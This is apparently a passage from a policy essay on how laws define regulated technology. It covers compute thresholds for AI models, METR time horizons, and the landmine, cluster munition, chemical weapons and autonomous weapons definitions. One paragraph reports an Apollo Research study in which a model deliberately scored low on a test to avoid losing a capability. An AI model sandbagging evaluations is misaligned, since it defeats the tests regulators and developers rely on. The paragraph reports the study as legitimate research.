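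Distillation further reduces the computing needed to train a capable model. A developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model, and a distilled model with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. The AI Act's preamble counts computation spent on generating synthetic training data, but producing the answers takes far less computation than training the model that gives them. New York's original bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. California's definition has no such clause.

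Developers can also use more computation after training, when the model is run. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes fifty attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems that it fails when it has to answer immediately. None of this computation counts towards a training threshold.

Limits on training compute leave out what a company builds around the model, which is their most serious omission for a law about autonomy. The bookkeeper's chatbot and the agent that pays invoices overnight run on the same model, so their training compute is identical. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that laws built around individual models and systems will probably miss risks that arise when companies put agents to work. Under the AI Act, the extra duties for systemic risk fall on the company that supplies the model, which may not be the company that gives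 it access to a bank account.

The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, number of users, access to tools and "level of autonomy", although the annex does not explain how to measure autonomy. These powers are more flexible than the American arrangements for MTOPS. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

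### Could a law measure autonomy instead?

The best-known attempt at something close to it comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's estimated chance of success is

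1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The quantity *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The hours are human working time, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's horizon was just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes in November 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In February 2026 METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and called the measurement extremely noisy because the model could do nearly all the tasks. Models have improved considerably since then, making the problem worse. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

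If a law had set a threshold of 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 exceeded it. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks and the required success rate. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to about 5 hours and 20 minutes. A five-hour threshold would then have started to cover Opus 4.5, although the model had not changed. The required success rate matters even more. METR's original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes when the required rate was 80 percent instead of 50.

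A legal threshold would also give developers a reason to want low scores. A company could test its model with poor tools or too little computing time, or train it to fail the longest tasks. A model might also underperform without anyone asking it to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with a document explaining that a score above 50 percent would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. The model got 34 percent of the answers right, compared with 99 percent when the document gave it a reason to do well. A statute that attached duties to a high score would create a similar incentive, and later models would probably be trained on its text.

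The time horizon describes a capability, so even a perfect measurement of it would not settle how autonomous a system is. A legislature could use it to identify models that might be left alone for a long time, but not to find out which models anyone has left alone.

### Compute as a first filter

A model can't lower its training compute figure by deliberately answering badly, because the developer calculates the figure from its own records. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), argue that this makes training compute a good first filter. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, while there is still time to prepare, and the threshold spares the great majority of developers, who never come near it. Heim and Koessler think regulators should use the threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, and should base stricter duties on the results.

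Critics reply that the filter is unreliable. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in September 2024 partly because small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. But the new law mostly requires disclosure, so a mistake about which models it covers does less harm.

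A fixed threshold also goes out of date in two ways. As developers spend more, it covers models that are no longer unusual. GPT-4 was the first model to reach 10^25 operations, and two years later, by June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above that level. As methods improve, capable models also need less computing and fall below the threshold. Raising the number helps with the first problem but worsens the second, so adjusting it, as American officials did with MTOPS, isn't enough to keep it current.

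Heim and Koessler's case is still persuasive where the regulator can reach models that the filter misses in another way. The Commission can do so by designating models under Annex XIII. California has no such power, so a distilled model that stays below 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53, however capable it is and however long its owner leaves it running unsupervised.

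## Tests of design and purpose: landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons

Some laws classify a thing by what it is for rather than by how heavy or fast it is. A test of design depends on what the makers built it to do, as shown by its parts and plans. A test of purpose depends on what the owner means to do with it, which can change quickly even if the object stays the same. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rely mainly on design, while the Chemical Weapons Convention relies mainly on purpose. Each treaty also has exemptions, and most of the arguments have been about those.

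### One word in two mine treaties

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or catches its tripwire. An anti-vehicle mine is meant for trucks and tanks and usually takes much more weight to set off. In May 1996 the members of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons tightened its rules on mines. Under the new text, *Amended Protocol II*, a mine counts as anti-personnel if its makers "primarily designed" it to explode when a person touches it or comes near. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, uses the same wording without "primarily".

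The word "primarily" matters when a mine has two uses. A manufacturer might build a mine that explodes under either a truck or a foot, and sell it as a way of closing roads to trucks. Under the 1996 definition, an army could argue that killing people is only the mine's secondary function. That argument fails under the Ottawa definition, because it is enough that the makers designed the mine to explode when a person comes near, whatever else they designed it to do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had opposed "primarily" because it feared this kind of abuse.

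Governments had a more respectable reason for the word "primarily". Many anti-vehicle mines carry an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine when someone tries to lift or disarm it and so stops enemy soldiers from clearing the minefield. The device works by killing a person, so a strict reader might say that it turns the whole mine into an anti-personnel mine. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996), Germany read out a statement for itself and 19 other countries, including the United States and Britain. They understood "primarily" to mean only that an anti-handling device does not turn an anti-vehicle mine into an anti-personnel mine.

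The Ottawa negotiators dropped the word "primarily" from the treaty and added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, report that both changes appeared in Austria's second draft, of March 1997. Both men were in the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations in Oslo that September. There, the United States asked to exempt anti-personnel mines that form part of a mixed system with other mines, and Australia asked to exempt mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The conference refused both requests, the second partly because nobody believed that such mines existed. It did accept another Australian proposal, that an improvised device counts as an anti-personnel mine if it functions as one.

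### Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off

The exemption was controversial from the start. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines called it "the major weakness in the treaty", as Human Rights Watch recalls in *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002). Campaigners thought many of the exempted mines could kill a passer-by just as an anti-personnel mine does.

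The negotiators had tried to prevent this. Following a British proposal, they defined an anti-handling device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. Several governments concluded that a device that a mere touch sets off is not an anti-handling device, so the exemption does not cover a mine fitted with one. A farmer who knocks against a buried mine with a hoe, for example, has not intentionally disturbed it. Maslen and Herby call this the doctrine of the innocent act.

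Sensitive fuzes are harder to classify because the main trigger itself causes the problem. Some anti-vehicle mines have a tilt rod, an upright stick that a passing vehicle pushes over, and others have a tripwire. Somebody walking through long grass can set off either. The Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* also lists magnetic, acoustic, infrared and vibration sensors among the devices at issue. The makers of a tilt-rod mine may have intended it only for vehicles, but they chose a trigger that a person can also set off.

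Many parties to the treaty, the ICRC and the campaign hold that a mine is an anti-personnel mine if an innocent act can set it off, whatever its label. A few governments disagreed, and the question was still contentious when Landmine Monitor published *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006). According to the ICRC's table of national positions (2006), Germany said that an anti-vehicle mine must be treated as an anti-personnel mine if a person can set it off accidentally. Estonia's position was that mines with tripwires or tilt rods should not be used.

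The disagreement is about what "designed" means. The tilt-rod mine is legal if the word refers to what the makers intended, but banned if it refers to what the trigger will foreseeably do. The second reading fits the treaty's aim better and is easier to apply, because anyone can test a trigger but not a designer's thoughts. However, it comes close to replacing the test of design with a test of effect, which the treaty's text does not clearly do. In practice, each government applies the definition to its own stocks. According to the United Nations (2001), some governments had already banned and destroyed anti-vehicle mines that they considered as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines.

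Deleting "primarily" did make it harder for a government to keep ordinary anti-personnel mines by calling them something else. A government that wants such mines has to leave the treaty. Droege and Brehm (2025) noted in *Anti-personnel mines* that several states were openly questioning their membership. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all worried about Russia, then left between December 2025 and February 2026.

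### The cluster munition exemption

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. In the United Nations' introductory note to the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, Riordan, a New Zealand military judge, traces the humanitarian case against these weapons to their tendency to hit soldiers and civilians alike and to the large numbers of unexploded submunitions they leave behind, which go on killing people for years. Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah left many thousands of unexploded submunitions in Lebanese fields, schools and markets. Some governments proposed allowing any munition with a failure rate below one percent. Critics answered that such rates came from tests in ideal conditions, whereas in war submunitions land in trees, on soft ground and on roofs.

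The convention that governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008 therefore does not use reliability figures. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all of five conditions "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". A self-destruct mechanism alone therefore does not exempt a munition. A British statute reprints the five conditions in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010).

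Jenzen-Jones (2021) applied the definition to five weapons in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*. The table gives the results for four of them: two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, and two aircraft bombs, the American Sensor Fuzed Weapon and the Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D.

| Condition | SMArt 155 | BONUS | Sensor Fuzed Weapon | RBK-500 SPBE-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
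| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 2 | 2 | 40 | 15 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 6–7 kg | 6.5 kg | 3.4 kg | 17.3 kg |
| Each designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Result | Exempt | Exempt | Cluster munition | Cluster munition |

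### An exemption for weapons that find their own targets

The third condition means that a submunition must find its own target. A SMArt 155 shell releases two submunitions, which spiral down on parachutes. Each scans an area of about 35,000 square metres with infrared and radar sensors and compares what it detects with stored target profiles. If something matches, the submunition fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. If nothing matches, it destroys itself before landing, and if that fails, its battery runs down so that it can no longer detonate as designed. BONUS submunitions use small wings instead of parachutes and cover a similar area in less than four seconds. The newer version also measures an object's shape with a laser and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide.

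The gunner chooses an area, and the submunition selects and hits a vehicle there without anyone approving that particular target. The convention would prohibit a shell with two equally heavy submunitions that exploded on landing, so the exemption favors weapons that select their own targets.

The drafters had a humanitarian reason for this. A submunition that attacks one vehicle doesn't spread explosions across a village, and one that destroys or disables itself is less likely to kill a child later. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Germany told the conference that the aim was to ban munitions for attacking areas and allow those for attacking single targets. The campaign's own researchers accept the result, and the Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* does not count SMArt 155 as a cluster munition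 because it meets the five conditions.

But the conditions don't require a submunition to choose the right target, and a "single target object" could be a bus. Jenzen-Jones reports that most existing models have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, though newer ones are better. The manufacturer's slides for *155 BONUS* (2002) describe a trial of 25 submunitions in which 19 detected a target and three gave false alarms. The exemption deals with the harms the drafters had seen in Lebanon and leaves mistaken targets to the general laws of war. This gap now matters in practice because Ukraine has used such shells against Russian vehicles since 2022. The Armourer's Bench's *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* shows the remains of a SMArt 155 found near Kreminna in March 2023.

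### How the conditions came about

Humanitarian reasoning explains only part of the list. *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the negotiations from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that most proposed exemptions were "fronts" for keeping weapons that governments already owned. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who led the talks on the definition, asked each government to show, in front of the ICRC and campaigners, what harm its weapon did or did not cause. A former British bomb disposal expert was on hand to check technical claims. Britain had hoped to keep its M-85 submunition, which had a self-destruct mechanism, but the M-85 did not meet all the conditions.

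France was more successful in keeping APACHE, a weapon for destroying runways. It found that an upper weight limit would exclude APACHE from the definition. Norway proposed both an upper and a lower limit. A Norwegian defence scientist had suggested using weight to simplify the definition and close loopholes, and both countries also wanted to protect weapons like BONUS. The limits of 4 and 20 kilograms thus had a humanitarian rationale but also suited particular weapons.

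Other delegations objected on 26 May 2008. Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary and said that the text favoured one technology. Slovakia asked why self-destruction had to be electronic. Finland and Benin worried that technical criteria would go out of date, and Venezuela said there was no evidence that a munition meeting all of them would be safe. The ICRC defended the weight limit, saying it would "future-proof" the treaty by stopping governments from getting around the limit on numbers. Without it, for instance, an army could fire more shells with nine tiny bomblets in each.

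The Sensor Fuzed Weapon is the best evidence for the objectors. Its 40 submunitions look for individual targets and have both safety features, and Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons. It misses the exemption only because of the number and weight of its submunitions. This looks like overreach, although unexploded submunitions have been found after real attacks, despite one American serviceman's claim of a "zero dud rate". Jenzen-Jones concludes that a Russian rocket would be exempt, even though it carries five of the same submunitions as the RBK-500, which the convention bans. The easiest way to change a weapon's legal status is therefore to put fewer submunitions in each carrier, without changing the submunitions themselves. A test meant to assess design ends up depending on numbers, and it has the same weaknesses as the numerical tests for warships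 and missiles.

### Chemicals and the general purpose criterion

Chemicals pose a different problem because some, such as chlorine, are not designed as weapons. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Banning chlorine would shut down much of the chemical industry, while a treaty that listed only nerve agents would leave armies free to use chlorine as a weapon.

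The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, solves this with a test called the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, as reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

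The owner must therefore have a permitted purpose and hold a type and amount of chemical that fits it. A laboratory with a few grams of sarin for testing gas masks can meet both requirements. Its stated purpose would not explain a stock of five tonnes, and an inspector would not need to know the director's intentions to see that. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already used a similar formula, banning germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, as the U.S. government's *CWC Article by Article* points out.

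Three lists, called schedules, support the criterion. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. A chemical intended as a weapon is banned as a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains.

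In January 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The attack was illegal even though chlorine is in none of the convention's schedules.

### Adding Novichok to the list

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret from the 1970s, and the convention's original schedules did not list them. In March 2018 somebody used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In November 2019 the convention's members added several groups of these agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020.

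The attack was already illegal, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. Listing the agents added supervision by requiring governments to declare any stocks and accept the tonnage limit and inspections. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not itself on the list. The list was out of date within three months, but the general purpose criterion still covered the poison.

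But a broad definition could not establish who was responsible. SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats* records that many delegations condemned the poisoning in 2021. Forty-five countries sent Russia formal questions, and the American government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says that Russia never gave a substantive answer.

### The law-enforcement exemption

The most disputed of the permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police forces wanted to keep tear gas, which the convention allows them to use but forbids as a method of warfare. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argue in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that tear gas is a toxic chemical like any other under the convention, so it is a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

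The text did not settle whether police could use chemicals stronger than irritants such as tear gas. In October 2002 Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system and then stormed the building. Russia's health minister described the chemical as a derivative of fentanyl. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to an American statement in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. On one reading of the exemption, police may use only irritants. On the other, the word "including" shows that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so a stronger chemical is lawful if its type and quantity suit the operation.

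The second reading made evasion easy, because a government could develop a chemical for war and describe the work as police research. The United States said it had long suspected some countries of doing this, and named Russia and Iran in its report.

On 1 December 2021 the convention's members decided that the aerosolised use of these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) gives the reasoning. Somebody filling a theatre with an aerosol can't adjust the dose for each person, as an anaesthetist can, because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and it has to work before the hostage-takers can respond. A dose that quickly disables one person may therefore kill another. The decision adds that a device specifically designed to harm people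 by releasing such an aerosol is itself a chemical weapon.

Fifty-two countries sponsored the decision, according to the OPCW (2021), and it passed by 85 votes to 10. It revised the convention by reinterpreting it. A formal amendment fails if a single member votes against it, so any of the ten opponents could have blocked one. The American claim that the vote effectively ended the exemption is overstated. Police may still use tear gas, and the decision covers only aerosols, so it leaves open the use of the same drugs in a dart, for example. It is also explicitly based on the present state of science, which the OPCW's scientific advisers have been asked to keep under review.

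### When purpose is a good test

Purpose tests remain useful as technology changes. The general purpose criterion covered Novichok agents for more than twenty years before anyone listed them, and nobody can escape it by inventing a new molecule. By contrast, the American limit on computer exports had to be raised every few years. The cluster munition exemption is more likely to become outdated than the general purpose criterion because it names particular weights, numbers and electronic parts.

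The main weakness of a purpose test is that purpose is hard to prove. A tank of chlorine looks the same whether its owner plans to clean water or attack a town, and the owner is the first to state its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by comparing the stated purpose with the types and quantities in store. A design test relies on firmer evidence, the object itself, but it works badly for general-purpose technology, and negotiators in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have rejected one.

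A language model is more like chlorine than a landmine, because customers decide most of its uses. A statute on "agents primarily designed to make payments" would not cover an all-purpose office assistant with access to the company's bank account. Deleting "primarily" might extend the statute to every model that can fill in a web form. If the statute applied according to the company's purpose instead, the easiest way for the company to avoid it would be to rewrite the product description. A regulator could check that description against the agent's permissions and spending limit, much as inspectors check a chemical store. For example, an agent whose stated purpose is to draft payments for approval does not need authority to send €50,000 by itself.

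## Tests of function: weapons that select and engage targets

A function test identifies the critical tasks in an activity and classifies a system by whether a person intervenes in them. For a payment, the tasks might be choosing the payee, setting the amount and sending the money. For an attack, they are usually identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it (using force against it). A weapon that can do all three without human intervention counts as autonomous, even if its electronics are crude.

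Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss how to define lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In September 2026 they agreed on a description of LAWS, part of which closely resembles a 2012 American policy document.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are supervised, meaning an operator can watch them work and stop them. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these classes depend mainly on the operator's role rather than how sophisticated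 the weapon is.

The directive doesn't ban any of these classes. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before troops receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden missile attacks.

Homing munitions are hard to classify, and their class depends partly on how people use them. Suppose a ship fires a missile at an enemy vessel beyond the horizon. Near the end of the flight, the missile switches on its radar and steers towards whatever the radar detects. The directive treats such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, even though nobody intervenes after launch, provided that the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the radar will find only the target they selected. If the crew fired the same missile into a busy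 strait in the hope of hitting some warship, it would no longer count as semi-autonomous.

This treatment of homing munitions mattered a great deal to the Pentagon because, without the semi-autonomous class, a policy written for future weapons would have covered much of the existing arsenal. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the United States has had weapons with autonomous functions for eight decades, including heat-seeking missiles that entered combat in 1958.

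The 2023 revision kept the basic test. It replaced "human operator" with "operator", but Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change did not affect who must select the target.

### The British and Chinese definitions

Britain set a much higher threshold. Its 2011 military doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". An aircraft would qualify if a commander could tell it to stop supplies reaching a town and it could work out which roads to watch and what to attack. No weapon could do that in 2011, so Britain could keep all its existing weapons and still say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

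A House of Lords committee criticised this definition in 2018. According to Airforce Technology, the committee found that Britain was out of step with most other governments, including those of the United States, Norway and France, which looked at the level of human involvement. The committee also thought the ambiguity limited Britain's part in international debates. By 2023 the Ministry of Defence was telling another Lords committee that it had no operative definition. The old threshold has also become harder to apply, because AI agents now take a broad instruction and work out the steps, and people disagree about whether this amounts to understanding.

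In a working paper of April 2018, China proposed defining autonomous weapons by five features. The weapon must be lethal, operate without human intervention or control during its entire task, and be impossible to stop once it has started. It must also kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what people expect. A weapon that lacks any of these features falls outside the definition.

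Three existing weapons show how much the definitions differ. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden University dissertation, says Phalanx has arguably met the American definition for decades, and quotes the US Navy's description of it as "autonomously performing its own search". Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. The third is an ordinary anti-personnel landmine.

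| Weapon | American directive | British doctrine of 2011 | Chinese paper of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous, supervised, and exempt from senior review when defending a crewed ship | Not autonomous | Outside: the crew can stop it, and it doesn't learn |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Outside: it attacks only radars, and it doesn't learn |
| Landmine | Outside: the directive excludes mines by name | Not autonomous | Outside: it has four of the features, but it doesn't learn |

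The landmine, by far the simplest of the three, comes closest to meeting the Chinese definition. This is odd for a definition of advanced weapons, and it happens because two of the features, being indiscriminate and being impossible to stop, are faults unrelated to AI. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate weapons, and few armies would want a weapon they could never stop.

Each government's definition suited its own forces. The Pentagon could keep buying homing missiles and ship defences without extra reviews. Britain could disclaim autonomous weapons altogether. China called in 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, under a definition that would have excluded its own drones. A definition with a high threshold lets a government support a ban while giving up very little, though this doesn't prove that the governments chose their definitions for these reasons.

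### Three verbs and a combination of parts

The Geneva group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition of LAWS and the means of ensuring human control as the main disagreements. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft text after each round of talks.

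The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon and other technology that can identify a target, select it and engage it while no human operator intervenes in those tasks. Three sub-paragraphs, A to C, qualify this description. It later became paragraph 25 of the group's final report, and the group's members argued about it until the last day.

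One dispute was over which verbs to list. To meet the definition, a weapon has to perform every listed task by itself, so each added verb narrows the category. Negotiators dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues for removing it again in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), because armies spread identification over many stages and people always do some of it.

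Sari uses Harpy as an example. Its designers and operators decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, build a library of radar signals and set how closely a signal must match. After launch, the weapon searches for signals, compares them with the library and attacks a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon breaks off. Both the people and the machine help identify the target, so a government could claim that its engineers did the identifying when they built the library. Sari would keep only "select" and "engage", and read "select" as including identification.

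The group kept all three tasks. Sub-paragraph A addresses the claim about the engineers more directly. In the December draft, a system isn't excluded just because an operator sets the "parameters" of a target. Choosing the signals in Harpy's library therefore wouldn't make Harpy any less autonomous.

The phrase "functionally integrated" was meant to cover weapons whose parts are in different places. For example, a drone might find and choose a target and a missile launcher several kilometres away fire at it. If the definition covered only single machines, a manufacturer could avoid it by putting the sensor and the explosive in separate vehicles. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico called the phrase crucial for this reason on 31 August 2026, and Britain replied that the phrase had no settled meaning.

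In den Bosch replaced it that afternoon with components that "operate together". Most delegations accepted the change. Pakistan did so on the understanding that the text still covered parts in separate units. Bangladesh worried that the new phrase was less clear for networks in which each component does something different. Australia also said it did not understand the text to cover software that only supplies information. On that reading, AI that recommends targets to an officer would remain outside the definition, even if the officer approved nearly every recommendation.

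### The word "lethal"

The group's mandate concerns "lethal" weapons, but a weapon that can kill may also destroy an empty truck or wound somebody. Sub-paragraph B of the December draft therefore keeps a system within the definition even if someone can use it without causing loss of life.

Some governments also wanted the main sentence to mention killing, so in den Bosch added on 31 August that the system must engage a target "with lethal force". He told Panama that he needed the words to get consensus. Panama asked about a civilian who loses a limb in an attack but survives, and pointed out that the laws of war do not define lethal force. Switzerland proposed "force" alone, and Brazil proposed "physical force", which would have excluded electronic jamming, for instance, without raising the question of death.

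South Korea and Australia saw no contradiction, because the main sentence would describe the force a system could use, while sub-paragraph B would deal with a particular use. Pakistan was willing to consider the phrase only on that reading. It said that if "lethal" described the outcome, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired.

That reply works for Harpy attacking an unmanned radar, because Harpy's warhead could kill people. It works less well for a system built to disable equipment and unlikely to kill anyone. The American directive avoids this problem because, according to the text in CNAS (2023), it applies to force that is lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, which includes jamming.

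### What a weapon can do and what its makers designed it to do

The December draft covered systems that "can" perform the three tasks, but India preferred "designed to". On 31 August, in den Bosch introduced wording in which the components "operate together to" identify, select and engage, which left out "can". India liked this as a compromise. Ireland objected that readers could take it as a reference to the designers' intent, and Britain, Russia, Pakistan and the United States also asked for "can" to return.

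China went further and asked to limit the definition to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a system whose main purpose is to mark targets or light up a battlefield. Such a system might hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China thought including it would stretch the definition too far.

This would have brought back the word "primarily", which the Ottawa negotiators had deleted from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in 1997. It would also have excluded more than battlefield lights. A government could say that it had designed Harpy primarily to destroy radars, and that the deaths of their crews were incidental. The same argument could exclude most anti-tank weapons.

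In den Bosch answered with the example of the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War, which was designed to shoot down aircraft but turned out to be extremely effective against tanks. He added that designers' intentions are often unclear and that most delegations did not want to start discussing them. Ireland had already called "designed to" another loophole.

On 4 September, before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record how he understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, including the manner of engagement. On his reading, a system's intended purpose and primary function make no difference. He added that the group had considered proposals to use tests based on either one and had not adopted them.

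Defining autonomy by capability rather than use makes the definition harder to evade. A navy can't exempt Phalanx by ordering crews to approve each shot, because the gun can still fire without them. But a capability test also covers weapons that nobody uses autonomously. One software update could bring thousands of drones into the category at once, even if their owners never switched the new function on. That looks like overreach for drones that a person always controls, although their owners might switch the function on as soon as a war went badly.

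### A specific group of targets

The later drafts added a second sentence to sub-paragraph A that excludes a system from the definition when the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine the specific target, or group of targets, that the system will engage. This is the most important exclusion in the text, and delegates spent much of 31 August debating where to place one adjective in it.

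Suppose an officer sees a column of eight military trucks and launches a weapon at it, and the weapon chooses which truck to hit. In den Bosch proposed that people must have determined a "specific group of targets", and the officer's choice of the column satisfies that wording. The ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that this would require a person to determine the individual trucks, whereas a "specific group" might be little more than a broad category within which the weapon chose its own targets.

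In den Bosch replied that the alternative made "group" superfluous, since a group would mean the same as several specific targets. Mexico, Pakistan and Austria accepted this and were happy to delete the word. SIPRI (2023) describes a similar dispute about the laws of war themselves, over whether a "specific military objective" can be a class of targets or must be something narrower.

The understanding of 4 September kept "specific group" but defined it fairly narrowly. The people responsible for the attack must have determined the group themselves. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that they had identified. A class of targets doesn't qualify, so if an operator sets a weapon to search for tanks and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it remains a LAWS. The column of eight trucks is therefore a specific group, but "any military truck in this valley" is not.

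The American directive similarly describes semi-autonomous weapons as engaging "specific target groups". CNAS describes a weapon that fits both texts, a ground-launched missile that the Army designed to carry six smaller munitions, called BAT, up to 190 miles. Operators would select a concentrated group of armoured vehicles, and each munition would then find and attack one of them by itself. Under the Geneva exclusion, BAT would be outside the definition whenever the operators had selected the group. The German artillery shell SMArt 155 would also be outside it if the gunners had spotted a tank platoon, but inside it if they fired at an area where they only expected to find tanks.

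But the consequences differ. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need the Pentagon's senior review, but the rest of the directive still applies, including the requirement that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. A weapon that meets the Geneva exclusion is entirely outside the group's text. New Zealand asked other delegations not to read the exclusion as exempting such weapons from safeguards that would otherwise be relevant. France noted that the ordinary laws of war apply to every weapon, whether or not it is a LAWS.

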